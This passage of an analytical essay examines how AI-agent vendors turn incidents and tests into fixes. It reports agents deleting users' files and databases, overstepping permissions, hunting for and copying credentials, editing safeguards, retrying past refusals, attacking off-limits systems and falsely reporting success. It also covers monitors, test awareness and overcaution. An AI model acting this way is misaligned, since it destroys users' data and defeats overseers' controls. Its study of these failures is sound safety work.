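More complete reporting would help even without an exact failure rate. If every vendor had to report how many production databases its agents had deleted and how many tasks they had performed, buyers could at least spot very large differences between vendors. Vendors would reasonably object that careless operators make their agents look bad, but they could publish separate figures for customers who had narrow permissions and tested backups.

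### Discipline without publicity

An optimist can reply that most pressure on vendors happens in private. When a bank's agent deletes something, the bank calls its account manager, sends the logs and demands an explanation before it renews. A vendor may care more about that call than about a million views online. Losing a bank that pays $5 million a year costs the vendor as much as losing more than 10,000 shops that pay $480 each.

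Large customers can also get better terms. In both Anysphere's and Cognition's business contracts, a signed order form takes priority over the standard text, so a bank could negotiate cover for lost data or a higher cap. Even the standard 12-month cap would be $5 million for this bank, though its losses could be far larger. Armilla advises companies to check whether their insurance covers the indemnities and guarantees they have given to customers, which suggests that some buyers already demand such promises.

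Private pressure may also give the vendor better information. The bank has engineers who can investigate, and it can share details with the vendor that it would never publish. A public complaint is often just an angry post and a screenshot. Because pressure can be private, the absence of lawsuits and visible cancellations is weak evidence that vendors face none.

This is probably the best case for optimism about liability and switching, but outsiders can't easily test it because the complaints and contracts are confidential. It also depends on the size of the customer. For example, a customer with little bargaining power reported on Railway's forum that they had lost a production database, and received an explanation of the documented behavior.

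Small customers may still benefit from the bank's complaint. If the vendor changes the shared product so that no agent can delete a database without a recoverable copy, every shop gets that protection at no extra cost. If the vendor instead gives the bank a private configuration with tighter permissions, the shops keep the old risk and never learn that the bank complained.

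## How vendors turn incidents into changes in products and models

After a customer complains that an agent deleted their data, the vendor might add a sentence to the agent's instructions, or the model developer might spend months training a better model. Either fix may keep that customer's data safe, but the two differ in which other customers benefit and in whether the model behaves any better outside the product where the failure happened.

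### Four kinds of repair

An instruction is text that the model reads at the start of every session, such as a rule to check a database's name before deleting anything in it. A vendor can add one within hours, but the model may still break it, as Lemkin's agent broke his code freeze. Another company's product built on the same model won't include the instruction.

Vendors can change a permission or default to limit what the agent can do, or to add a check that commands must pass. Such a change works however the model behaves, but only for people who keep the setting. Anthropic made this kind of change when it turned on auto mode by default, as it announced in *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026).

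An infrastructure provider can change the interface that agents call, as Railway did by delaying deletions. This protects all of the provider's customers from any agent's mistakes and from their own typos.

Retraining changes the model itself, so the effect reaches every product that adopts the new version.

| Repair | Who makes it | Who is protected | Does the model act differently elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
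| Instruction | Vendor | Users whose sessions include the instruction | No |
| Permission or default | Vendor or operator | Users who keep the setting | No |
| Infrastructure interface | Infrastructure provider | All its customers, whichever agent they use | No |
| Retraining | Model developer | Users of every product with the new version | Yes, though not always as intended |

Replit's separate databases, Railway's delay and Amazon's peer review did not change the model. A company that both trains the model and sells the agent can fix the product quickly and improve the model more slowly through training. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes an early example from Codex, the company's coding agent. When the model failed to apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, so an interruption between the two steps could lose the file. OpenAI planned to restrict risky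 sequences of edits within a week and to train future models to avoid this behavior.

Retraining can also spread an unwanted habit. According to WaveSpeed's *GPT-5.6 canary leak*, answers that mentioned goblins scored well in training for one optional personality, which accounted for 2.5% of traffic. Some of those answers then became training data, and the mentions spread to ordinary conversations. OpenAI commented that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, "does not guarantee that learned behaviors stay neatly scoped." As a stopgap, OpenAI gave Codex an instruction not to talk about goblins, and repeated it four times.

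Caution might spread in the same way, so that a model trained to protect a user's files also takes care with databases. The model might equally become reluctant to delete things that users want deleted.

### What OpenAI reported before the release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what a user intended. OpenAI published the card when only a small group of partners had access to Sol, thirteen days before it released the model, then its strongest, for general use on July 9, 2026.

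OpenAI had replayed its employees' past coding tasks with Sol and GPT-5.5 in a simulated environment, and a monitoring model had graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol reached that level more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found a similar increase when it monitored employees' real sessions, though it described the absolute rates as low.

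In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the card. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and stopped when the user objected. In another case, a job couldn't read its files, so Sol searched for stored credentials and copied them to another machine.

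OpenAI attributed such behavior to eagerness to finish and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Sol was also more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning settings, and instructions that stressed persistence could worsen the problem. OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks.

### The lost files and the lost database

Matt Shumer lost most of his files the day after the release. He had asked for a cleanup in Ultra mode, in which Sol coordinates several agents. According to the AI Incident Database, an agent assigned to review the work got a folder's location wrong and deleted his home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, adds that Shumer was testing the model at OpenAI's invitation and was 81 minutes into the session.

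Three days later the developer Bruno Lemos wrote, "GPT-5.6 Sol just deleted my entire production database." The database belonged to a side project. In the post, quoted in *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, he said no other model had ever done this to him. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes separate complaints from three developers. One of them said the damage began after the agent had finished the requested task.

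On July 16 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained what OpenAI had found in "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions most often happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox (which confines the agent's commands to chosen folders) or auto-review (a second model that checks risky actions). Sol would try to change the HOME variable to create a temporary folder, then delete the real home directory by mistake.

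On a Mac or Linux computer, the HOME variable holds the location of the user's home directory. Changing it temporarily makes other programs store their files in a scratch folder, which is useful for testing. But if the change applied to only one command, HOME has its usual value again by the time the agent cleans up, and an agent that deletes whatever HOME points to will delete the user's own files.

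That explains Shumer's loss, but probably not Lemos's. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol decided on its own to run "destructive integration tests" on the database. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often empty the database so each run starts clean. An agent can run them on a live database without being confused about home directories.

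The system card's warning also fits Lemos's case better than Shumer's. Shumer's agent carelessly deleted his files when it apparently meant to delete something else. Lemos's agent ran destructive tests that nobody had requested, which is the kind of liberty Sol took with the three virtual machines.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it retrained the model

Sottiaux announced three measures in July: a changed instruction to the model, more guidance toward safer permission modes, and further safeguards in the harness. He didn't mention retraining in the announcement. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* also quotes him promising a detailed postmortem within days and saying that such deletions happen "extremely rarely."

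According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI said in its August account that it had told Codex not to reuse system variables like HOME, strengthened its automated checks on risky deletions, and added reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behavior. Another report of that account, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relays The Decoder's reporting. It says that deletion commands now verify their target and that Codex can no longer enter full-access mode unintentionally, but it doesn't mention retraining.

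OpenAI probably added reinforcement learning, but this is less well documented than the product fixes. The evidence is a short, unsigned summary of Sottiaux's account. It omits which model received the training, how much there was, and whether it worked.

Retrained models also take time to reach the people who need them. OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated Sol on August 6, but Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July version, according to the update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). People running Sol as a coding agent therefore depended on the other repairs for at least the first four weeks.

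*Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex release from the same month, on August 5, that made auto-review defaults safer for models with strong cybersecurity skills and made permission changes easier to see. Neither change protects people who use Sol in another company's product.

### Quick correction of a known tendency

OpenAI identified the main cause within six days of Shumer's loss and had repairs in place within about six weeks. That is fast for any software company, and customers clearly played a part. Hyrax reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, phoned Shumer, who switched to a competing product anyway. This is the kind of pressure one would expect if the market argument is right.

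But OpenAI had already found the broader tendency in its own testing, and it released Sol with advice to supervise the model. A customer who read the system card could have avoided full-access mode, though few people read them before installing an update.

OpenAI's internal rules were also stricter than the ones it gave customers. Its *Running Codex safely* shows a company configuration that requires the sandbox and rules out full access, permitting only one mode for reading and one for writing within the workspace.

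Shumer wasn't the first to report mass deletion, either. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student using a GPT-5.4 model described asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project. Codex began deleting the whole drive and erased about 700 gigabytes. The student suggested safeguards for deletions in particular directories, similar to those OpenAI later added. As with Railway, an earlier complaint from someone without an audience doesn't seem to have led to the fix.

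Even a low rate of misbehavior can be noticeable to a busy operator, though OpenAI could argue that a much more useful model justifies it. OpenAI later reported that in a replay of 54,218 internal tasks, the monitor flagged Sol at severity 3 or above 73 times, or about once in 740 tasks. If that rate applied to a firm giving Sol 500 tasks a year, the firm would have roughly an even chance of at least one such event in that time. Most of the events might not be deletions, and OpenAI's employees may use the model more aggressively than customers do.

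The quick correction therefore supports the narrow claim that vendors fix a specific, embarrassing failure once enough people hear about it. It gives much less support to the idea that the prospect of losing customers stops vendors from releasing a model with a known problematic tendency.

### The test for overwriting a user's work

OpenAI was testing for data destruction well before Sol. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card explains that coding agents with access to file systems and similar tools can cause severe failures. For example, an agent asked to "clean the folder" may run a command that erases work the user wanted to keep.

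OpenAI trains the agent on one common version of this problem, in which the agent finds changes it didn't make and may wipe them out so that it can carry on. During reinforcement learning, another model plays a user who edits the same files while the agent works, and OpenAI rewards the agent for leaving those edits alone.

The test then puts a trained model in a similar situation and measures how often it preserves the user's changes. OpenAI published scores of 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, where 1 is perfect.

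Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested and deployed models with extra instructions to be careful, so their scores reflected the instructions as well as the training. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train the same care into the model and drop the instructions, partly so that the agent could work more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, but the two tied on a combined measure that also requires the agent to finish the task.

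The replay of employees' tasks and July's complaints both suggested that Sol was less safe than GPT-5.5, whereas these results alone suggested that the two were about equally safe. The overwrite score seems to measure a real but narrow skill. An agent can learn to respect edits that appear in its working folder and still delete a home directory, because that mistake doesn't look like a conflicting edit.

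### From Sol to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, less than two months after Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers destructive actions as part of a wider test in simulated workplace software, including email, project management and sales tools. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, items that are easy to confuse and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction on when the model must stop and ask.

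| Share of tests with the outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unwanted outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, no policy | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption, with policy | 1.0% | 0.3% |

In the table, adding an instruction to Sol cut unwanted outcomes by more than half, while switching to the new model, Astra, without the instruction cut them by more than four fifths. Adding the instruction to Astra made little further difference, apparently because Astra already behaved much as the policy required. Astra differs from Sol in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change in training.

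With the policy, which users get by default, Sol also scored 0.0% for destructive actions. Yet Sol deleted people's files in Codex, so a zero on this test doesn't guarantee that it will act safely elsewhere, and it doesn't rule out rare failures under the test's own conditions.

These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier scores. The overwrite test measures whether a coding agent preserves another person's edits, while the workplace test counts many kinds of harm in different software. The rise from 0.75 to 0.88 on the first and the fall from 2.9% to zero on the second both suggest progress, but they don't show how much safer Astra is than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

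### Anthropic's warnings and incident log

Anthropic has published similar warnings about its own models. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described the model as sometimes too eager. In one case, the model was asked to stop one process and stopped all of the user's processes. In another, it used a misplaced access token it had found. Two months later, an agent running Opus 4.6 found a token in an unrelated file and deleted PocketOS's database. Much as with Sol, the vendor documented the tendency and released the model, and a customer then suffered a loss.

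Anthropic also keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. Its article on building auto mode gives three examples: deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and trying to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributed all three to the model taking initiative the user hadn't intended.

A log like this has advantages over customer complaints. Anthropic's engineers can inspect the whole session, ask the colleague what they meant, and record an attempt that failed before it did harm. They also don't depend on a customer with a large following to publicize the problem. But Anthropic has described only a few entries and hasn't given the total number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate a rate or compare it with OpenAI's.

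Anthropic's auto mode article reports that the company's automated check missed 17% of 52 real examples of overeager actions. That is only about nine misses, so the margin of error is wide, but real failures are a better guide to what the check will face than invented ones. In this case, an incident led to a test and then to a changed default, while the model stayed the same.

OpenAI's fixes didn't protect Anthropic's customers. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported a very similar loss, also involving a mix-up over a variable. The session had automatically switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and the article suggests that the switch may have contributed. Sottiaux's explanation had been public since July, so any vendor could have tested its own agent for the same mistake, though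 nothing obliges vendors to do so.

### Better disposition or better test results

Astra took fewer destructive actions than Sol. This could be because Astra is generally more careful, or because OpenAI trained it on situations much like the tests. The second explanation is especially plausible for the overwrite scores because the training and the test share a design.

OpenAI has better evidence for Astra. It built several tests after training had finished, so Astra couldn't have been trained on them. In one test, auto-review has just refused an action, and the agent should stop or find a safer way to proceed. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, the agent meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

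OpenAI developed a third test in response to a security incident involving its models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test consisted of very hard hacking exercises with a tempting shortcut through a system the models weren't supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to target this test, though it does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in general.

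It is good practice to turn an incident into a test without also training on it, because the test then helps to show whether training on other incidents also prevents this one. If OpenAI had trained Astra on copies of the incident, the same score would have shown only that Astra had learned that case. Vendors have to weigh this benefit against the further deletions that training on the incident may prevent.

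Astra also did better in the replay of 54,218 tasks, with 34 flags at severity 3 or above against Sol's 73. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor relied on each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's does. Some of the difference could therefore be misbehavior that the monitor missed. This is less of a problem for deletions, because a command that erases a database is evidence of misconduct even without the written reasoning.

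Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would on a customer's server. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, although a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

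The improvement was uneven, which is more troubling for operators. Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, the kind of behavior behind the PocketOS deletion. In one replayed task, a user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In another task, it set up an hourly helper with far broader permissions than the job needed and turned off approval for each action.

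Outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute also found limits. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as slipping harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This responsiveness to clear instructions is valuable, but operators don't always know in advance what to forbid.

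The results suggest that Astra is more careful in general, not just better at one test, but they don't show that it is careful enough to run a production database without other protection. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a report by lasertiger on Codex's public issue tracker, describes a failure by GPT-6 Sol, a related model. The user says the agent wrecked systemd, the program that starts and manages a Linux server's services, and puts the cost at over $10,000. Nobody has confirmed this account. If it is accurate, a check that stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder might not have prevented the damage.

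*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* includes another unconfirmed report, which is harder to interpret. A contributor wrote that a friend's Documents folder emptied on September 22, the day the friend first used Codex. The sandbox was on, and the session log contained no command that deleted the folder. The cause could be a bug in the app or something unrelated, and retraining the model would not fix either one.

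### What excess caution costs

Tests that score only whether an agent avoids damage can make an overcautious agent look better than a useful one, because an agent that refuses every task will never delete a database. OpenAI's combined measure addresses this by giving credit only when the agent finishes the task and preserves the user's work.

Caution does more harm when the agent operates a live system. If a shop's checkout fails at three in the morning and the agent gets an access-denied error, stopping may be right, because somebody may have set that limit on purpose. But the shop then can't take orders until an engineer wakes up. OpenAI's test of whether agents respect barriers counts every attempt to find another route as a failure, so it can't measure how often an operator would have wanted the agent to keep trying.

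False alarms also add up. Anthropic reported that its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If a task has 40 checked actions, that is about one needless interruption every six tasks, which most people would tolerate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent would stop about twice per task.

Users who find approval prompts annoying can turn them off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex users once had to choose between frequent approvals and full access, which removed the interruptions along with most of the oversight. OpenAI created auto-review as a third option. If it had been only a slower, stricter mode, many of the people who lost files in July would probably still have chosen full access.

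Vendors have since removed some approval prompts that added little. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on August 20 Codex retired a policy of prompting users to approve every command that changed anything, even when the sandbox already limited the damage. Some security teams valued the policy as a second layer of protection. But because people quickly stop reading repeated prompts, removing redundant ones may well have made the remaining ones more effective.

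Customers give vendors much stronger feedback about excessive caution than about destructive actions. A firm that gives an agent 500 tasks a year may get needless questions in 100 of them. If the agent causes serious damage once in 2,000 tasks on average, the firm will most likely see none that year, so its complaints and its decision to renew will mostly reflect the questions. A vendor that relied only on customer feedback could easily conclude that its agent should ask fewer questions.

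## Practice environments and simulated deployments as substitutes for live failures

Vendors can look for an agent's failures before a customer loses data and complains. They can break a copy of a service on purpose and watch what the agent does, or replay old conversations with a new model before releasing it. Either method can produce thousands of episodes without harming anyone. How much a vendor learns depends on how closely those episodes resemble its customers' real work.

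### Breaking a copy on purpose

Engineers call the deliberate breaking of a system fault injection. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, describe a benchmark of 90 fault-injection problems. A typical problem has five steps:

1. The test software installs a copy of an application, such as a small social network, and sends it artificial user traffic.
2. It changes one setting so that the service handling user accounts uses the wrong network port. Users' requests start to fail.
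3. The agent reads logs and measurements and submits a written diagnosis.
4. The agent tries to repair the fault, using the same commands an engineer would use.
5. The test software compares the diagnosis with the known cause and checks whether the system is healthy again.

A model grades each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it names the right component. A human expert agreed with the model's verdict on 95 of 100 diagnoses.

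Agents that misdiagnosed a fault still repaired it 22% to 62% of the time, sometimes by applying a standard remedy for the symptom. That may be enough for a shop that is losing orders, but a high repair score doesn't prove that the agent understood what it was changing.

A repair score may also miss new damage. Suppose an agent gets the social network running by replacing a corrupted table of users with an empty one. Requests succeed again, but every account is gone. To catch this, the tester has to put known records in the table beforehand and count them afterwards.

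### Scores from the early benchmarks to the models of 2026

AIOpsLab, an older benchmark from Microsoft Research, deploys small cloud applications, injects faults and generates traffic, according to *RIVA* (2026). Its 86 tasks cover noticing, locating, explaining and repairing faults. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple agent solved 14.7% of them with GPT-4o mini, including one of the 13 repair tasks, and 57% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, including ten repair tasks.

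ITBench covers cloud spending and compliance as well as failures. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), describes its reported resolution rates as low. Clark and colleagues found weaknesses in both benchmarks. The program that causes the fault runs where the agent can find it and switch it off. An agent could also "solve" eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs in a loop, which clears the alert but leaves the fault in place.

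SREGym hides the fault injector and can add harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. In results from May 2026, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems without disturbances and 54% with them. Codex with GPT-5.4 solved 58% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 15% of the 13 problems based on new kinds of failure. Claude Code solved 28% of those 13 without disturbances and 49% with them. Disturbances should make the problems harder, so this increase shows that percentages from so few runs are rough.

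In one of the new problems, a disk returned occasional read errors. Claude Code and Stratus, the research agent that can undo its repairs, blamed the application in every run and never checked the disk.

AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym give credit for diagnosing faults as well as for repairing them. Damage counts against the agent if it leaves the service visibly unhealthy, but none of the three appears to deduct points for a destructive command along the way.

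*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and checked more thoroughly for damage. Eighteen combinations of agent and model each had three attempts at each of 12 jobs, such as repairing a storage cluster. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 completed 78% of its attempts perfectly, compared with 75% for Cursor with Grok 4.5 and 72% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.

A perfect score required more than a working service. Across all 18 combinations, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on basic function, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. Only two tasks included cleanup checks, so the cleanup figure may not apply more widely.

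An agent loses points on InfraBench if a check finds that data has disappeared or that another machine has become unreachable. Gao and colleagues also had a model review the agents' commands, though its findings don't affect the score. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, mostly attempts to find or read the grading programs. Three were destructive, including one that deleted a machine's live copy of a database.

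Thirteen of the 18 combinations made a subtler mistake at least once. In a database recovery task, they opened the database before copying its log of recent changes. Opening the database, even just to inspect it, can permanently discard the log entries needed for the recovery.

These benchmarks mostly give the agent one incident and then start afresh. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, so about six were usually active at once. The agent got a turn of up to 110 seconds every two minutes, and each fault lasted four to twelve minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Fixed rules with no language model came second. Few human engineers would cope with a new fault every minute either, and the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, weren't the strongest available.

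SRE-Marathon halves a run's score if the agent attempts a forbidden action, such as reading protected passwords, though no agent did. However, the score doesn't count ordinary harm to users, so a vendor that chose an agent by score alone could pick one that made the service worse. One method scored 23.5 even though it left users with 50% more failed or slow requests than if it had done nothing. Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Luna reduced such requests by 19% but scored only 14.3.

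### What agents learn from practice

Practice can also improve an agent. Yang and colleagues built AOI, in which one agent plans the investigation, another has read-only access, and a third can make changes from an approved list. When an attempt fails, another model reads the commands from that attempt and writes a corrected plan, which the planning agent uses as advice for its next attempt.

Reinforcement learning also changes the planning model itself. For each situation, the model proposes four possible next steps and a judge model scores them from 0 to 1. The training then weights each step by

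(score − average of the four) / standard deviation of the four

If the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so training makes the steps that scored 0.6 and 0.8 more likely and the other two less likely. This suits diagnosis, where several commands may be useful and no single one is correct.

The reinforcement learning used only successful attempts, made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the paper's full title refers to turning failed attempts "into Training Signals." The failed attempts were turned into written advice. On 37 tasks that Claude had failed, a small open model succeeded in 24.9% of attempts without training or advice, 29.7% with advice alone, 33.5% with training alone, and 33.8% with both. The advice therefore added almost nothing once the model had been trained. No version completed any of the three repair tasks.

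The Self-Defining Operator, the system by Li and colleagues, learns from a running cluster, a group of machines that software manages together. It writes its own repair instructions and small programs that recognize faults. Suppose a service crashes because a settings file is missing. The agent's repair instructions use a placeholder instead of the service's name, so they apply to other services too. The matching program checks the whole cluster for missing settings files without using a language model, and calls the agent if it finds a problem. If the program raises false alarms, the agent can narrow the check.

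This memory speeds up repairs of familiar faults but doesn't make them more likely to succeed. On 30 incidents with familiar faults, the agent fully solved 18 with its memory and 19 without it. On 30 with unfamiliar faults, it solved 17 either way.

A badly organized memory can make an agent worse. In a series of 200 incidents, an agent that searched raw records of earlier incidents solved 32%, compared with 63% for an agent with no memory. The agent with records tended to settle on the first past incident that looked relevant, even when later evidence pointed elsewhere. A vendor with a large archive of failures therefore can't expect an agent to improve just from reading it.

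Li and colleagues also found that the agent judged its own work poorly. Left to decide for itself when it had finished setting up each of 11 applications, it declared success every time, but only four worked. All 11 worked when there was a separate judge.

Both projects taught agents to diagnose faults or repair them faster. Neither measured whether practice made an agent more careful with a customer's data.

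### Results from a live network

Evidence from production is much scarcer. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 language-model systems for operating services and found only two, including Stratus, that could make changes. Neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in production.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), written by a member of Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes a system that repairs the live network of a major cloud provider. One agent sorts the incidents, another plans a repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and can undo the repair. For each category of incident, the system gains more freedom as its record improves and loses it after too many failures.

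Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It took unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, and there were no critical incidents.

These claims are impressive, but Malik doesn't say how many incidents there were, what share fell into supported categories, or how often the system reversed its repairs. The period is given only as "multiple months." If the supported categories covered a fifth of all incidents, a 90% success rate would mean the system handled 18% of the total. A record without critical incidents also means far more after 30,000 repairs than after 300.

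The 90% figure also partly reflects selection, since the system acts alone only on the kinds of failure it already handles well. That restriction is a sensible way to introduce an agent, but it means the figure gives little indication of how the agent would handle an unfamiliar failure.

A cloud provider that runs agents on its own network is unusually well placed to learn. It sees every incident, bears much of the loss and can restrict an agent the same day, so it depends less on customer complaints.

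### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation tests a new model on requests that people really made, whereas fault injection requires someone to choose the fault. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off conversations with an existing model after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behavior. If 30 replies in 100,000 show one kind, that rate is the forecast for the released model. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations to measure how accurate the forecast was.

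OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, meaning half of the forecasts were closer than that. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

Some forecasts were much further off. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases in 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

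The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they did better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those changes are the ones a vendor most needs to know about.

An error of a factor of 1.5 matters little for a failure that happens once in 100,000 messages, because most vendors would make the same decision whether the forecast was 1 in 67,000 or 1 in 150,000. But suppose an agent wipes a production database once in ten million messages. A simulation of one million messages would have about a 90% chance of containing no such failure, and the forecast would be zero. If it contained any, the forecast would be at least one in a million, or ten times the true rate. A vendor's agents handling ten billion messages a year would wipe about 1,000 databases in that time. OpenAI says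 the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted tests for rarer risks.

The 1.3 million conversations came from ChatGPT and left out the Codex coding agent. Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on what earlier commands returned, and running the commands for real could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues simulated about 120,000 of OpenAI employees' Codex sessions by having another model imitate the tools. That model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only services. A model asked to tell the simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance. OpenAI's pre-release warnings about GPT-5.6 Sol came partly from a similar replay.

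Even a convincing simulation may get an important detail wrong. A model imitating Railway's interface might have returned a confirmation prompt to the PocketOS agent, whereas the real interface deleted the volume immediately. A grader could still have flagged the attempt, but the vendor might have underestimated its consequences.

Replays have a large advantage over traditional tests because models rarely identify them as tests and so are less likely to behave unusually well. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests.

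### What a copy leaves out

A tester who injects a fault knows the right answer, but Zhao and colleagues point out that real incidents can develop gradually, overlap or start with an outside supplier. Finding every cause is hard even with injected faults. On one benchmark they cite, models named a correct service 76% of the time but the complete set of causes only 20.7% of the time.

Copies also lack real customers and the odd configurations that build up over years. The benchmark applications are mostly demonstration shops and booking sites with artificial traffic. PocketOS lost its database partly because a token had permissions its owner didn't know about, and DataTalks.Club lost its course platform after a state file was left on an old laptop. Both databases were working until an agent deleted them, so a benchmark that starts with a broken service and rewards its repair would probably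 have missed both failures.

Once somebody has described such an incident, a tester can recreate it, and this may be the best use of practice environments. For any one kind of dangerous situation, the rate of damage in production is

chance that the situation arises × chance that the agent then does damage

Suppose one task in 100 puts an access token with broad permissions within the agent's reach, and the agent misuses it one time in 20. The agent then does serious damage once in 2,000 tasks. A tester who recreates the situation 400 times can expect 20 failures, enough for a useful estimate of how often the agent misuses the token. But these runs don't show how often customers leave such tokens within the agent's reach, so the vendor still needs data from real use.

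Rare combinations are much harder to cover. Thirty unusual conditions can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and testing every group of three 400 times would take about 1.6 million runs. SREGym's software can create 3,623 pairings of one fault with one component, but its designers have fully checked only 90 problems.

### The comparison with flight simulators

An optimist could argue that other industries have the same problem and train for it successfully. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures that many will never face with passengers on board, and nuclear plant operators practice for accidents. A simulator doesn't need to include every emergency, because pilots learn to keep control of the aircraft while they work out what is wrong, and they can use that skill in emergencies nobody rehearsed. An agent might likewise learn to check what it is about to delete, even on systems it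 never practiced on.

This is a good reason to invest in practice. Unlike a pilot, one model can practice in thousands of copies at once, and everyone who uses it benefits. But the evidence that skills learned this way carry over beyond the practice tasks is mixed. AOI's training raised overall success on 63 tasks outside its training set from 33.7% to 42.9%, but success on the repair tasks stayed at 14.3%.

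Simulation is also easier in aviation. Aircraft of the same type behave almost identically, so one simulator can serve thousands of pilots, but every firm sets up its servers differently. Bainbridge recommended simulators for keeping plant operators in practice but warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Regulators also require airline pilots to practice.

### Who pays for the practice

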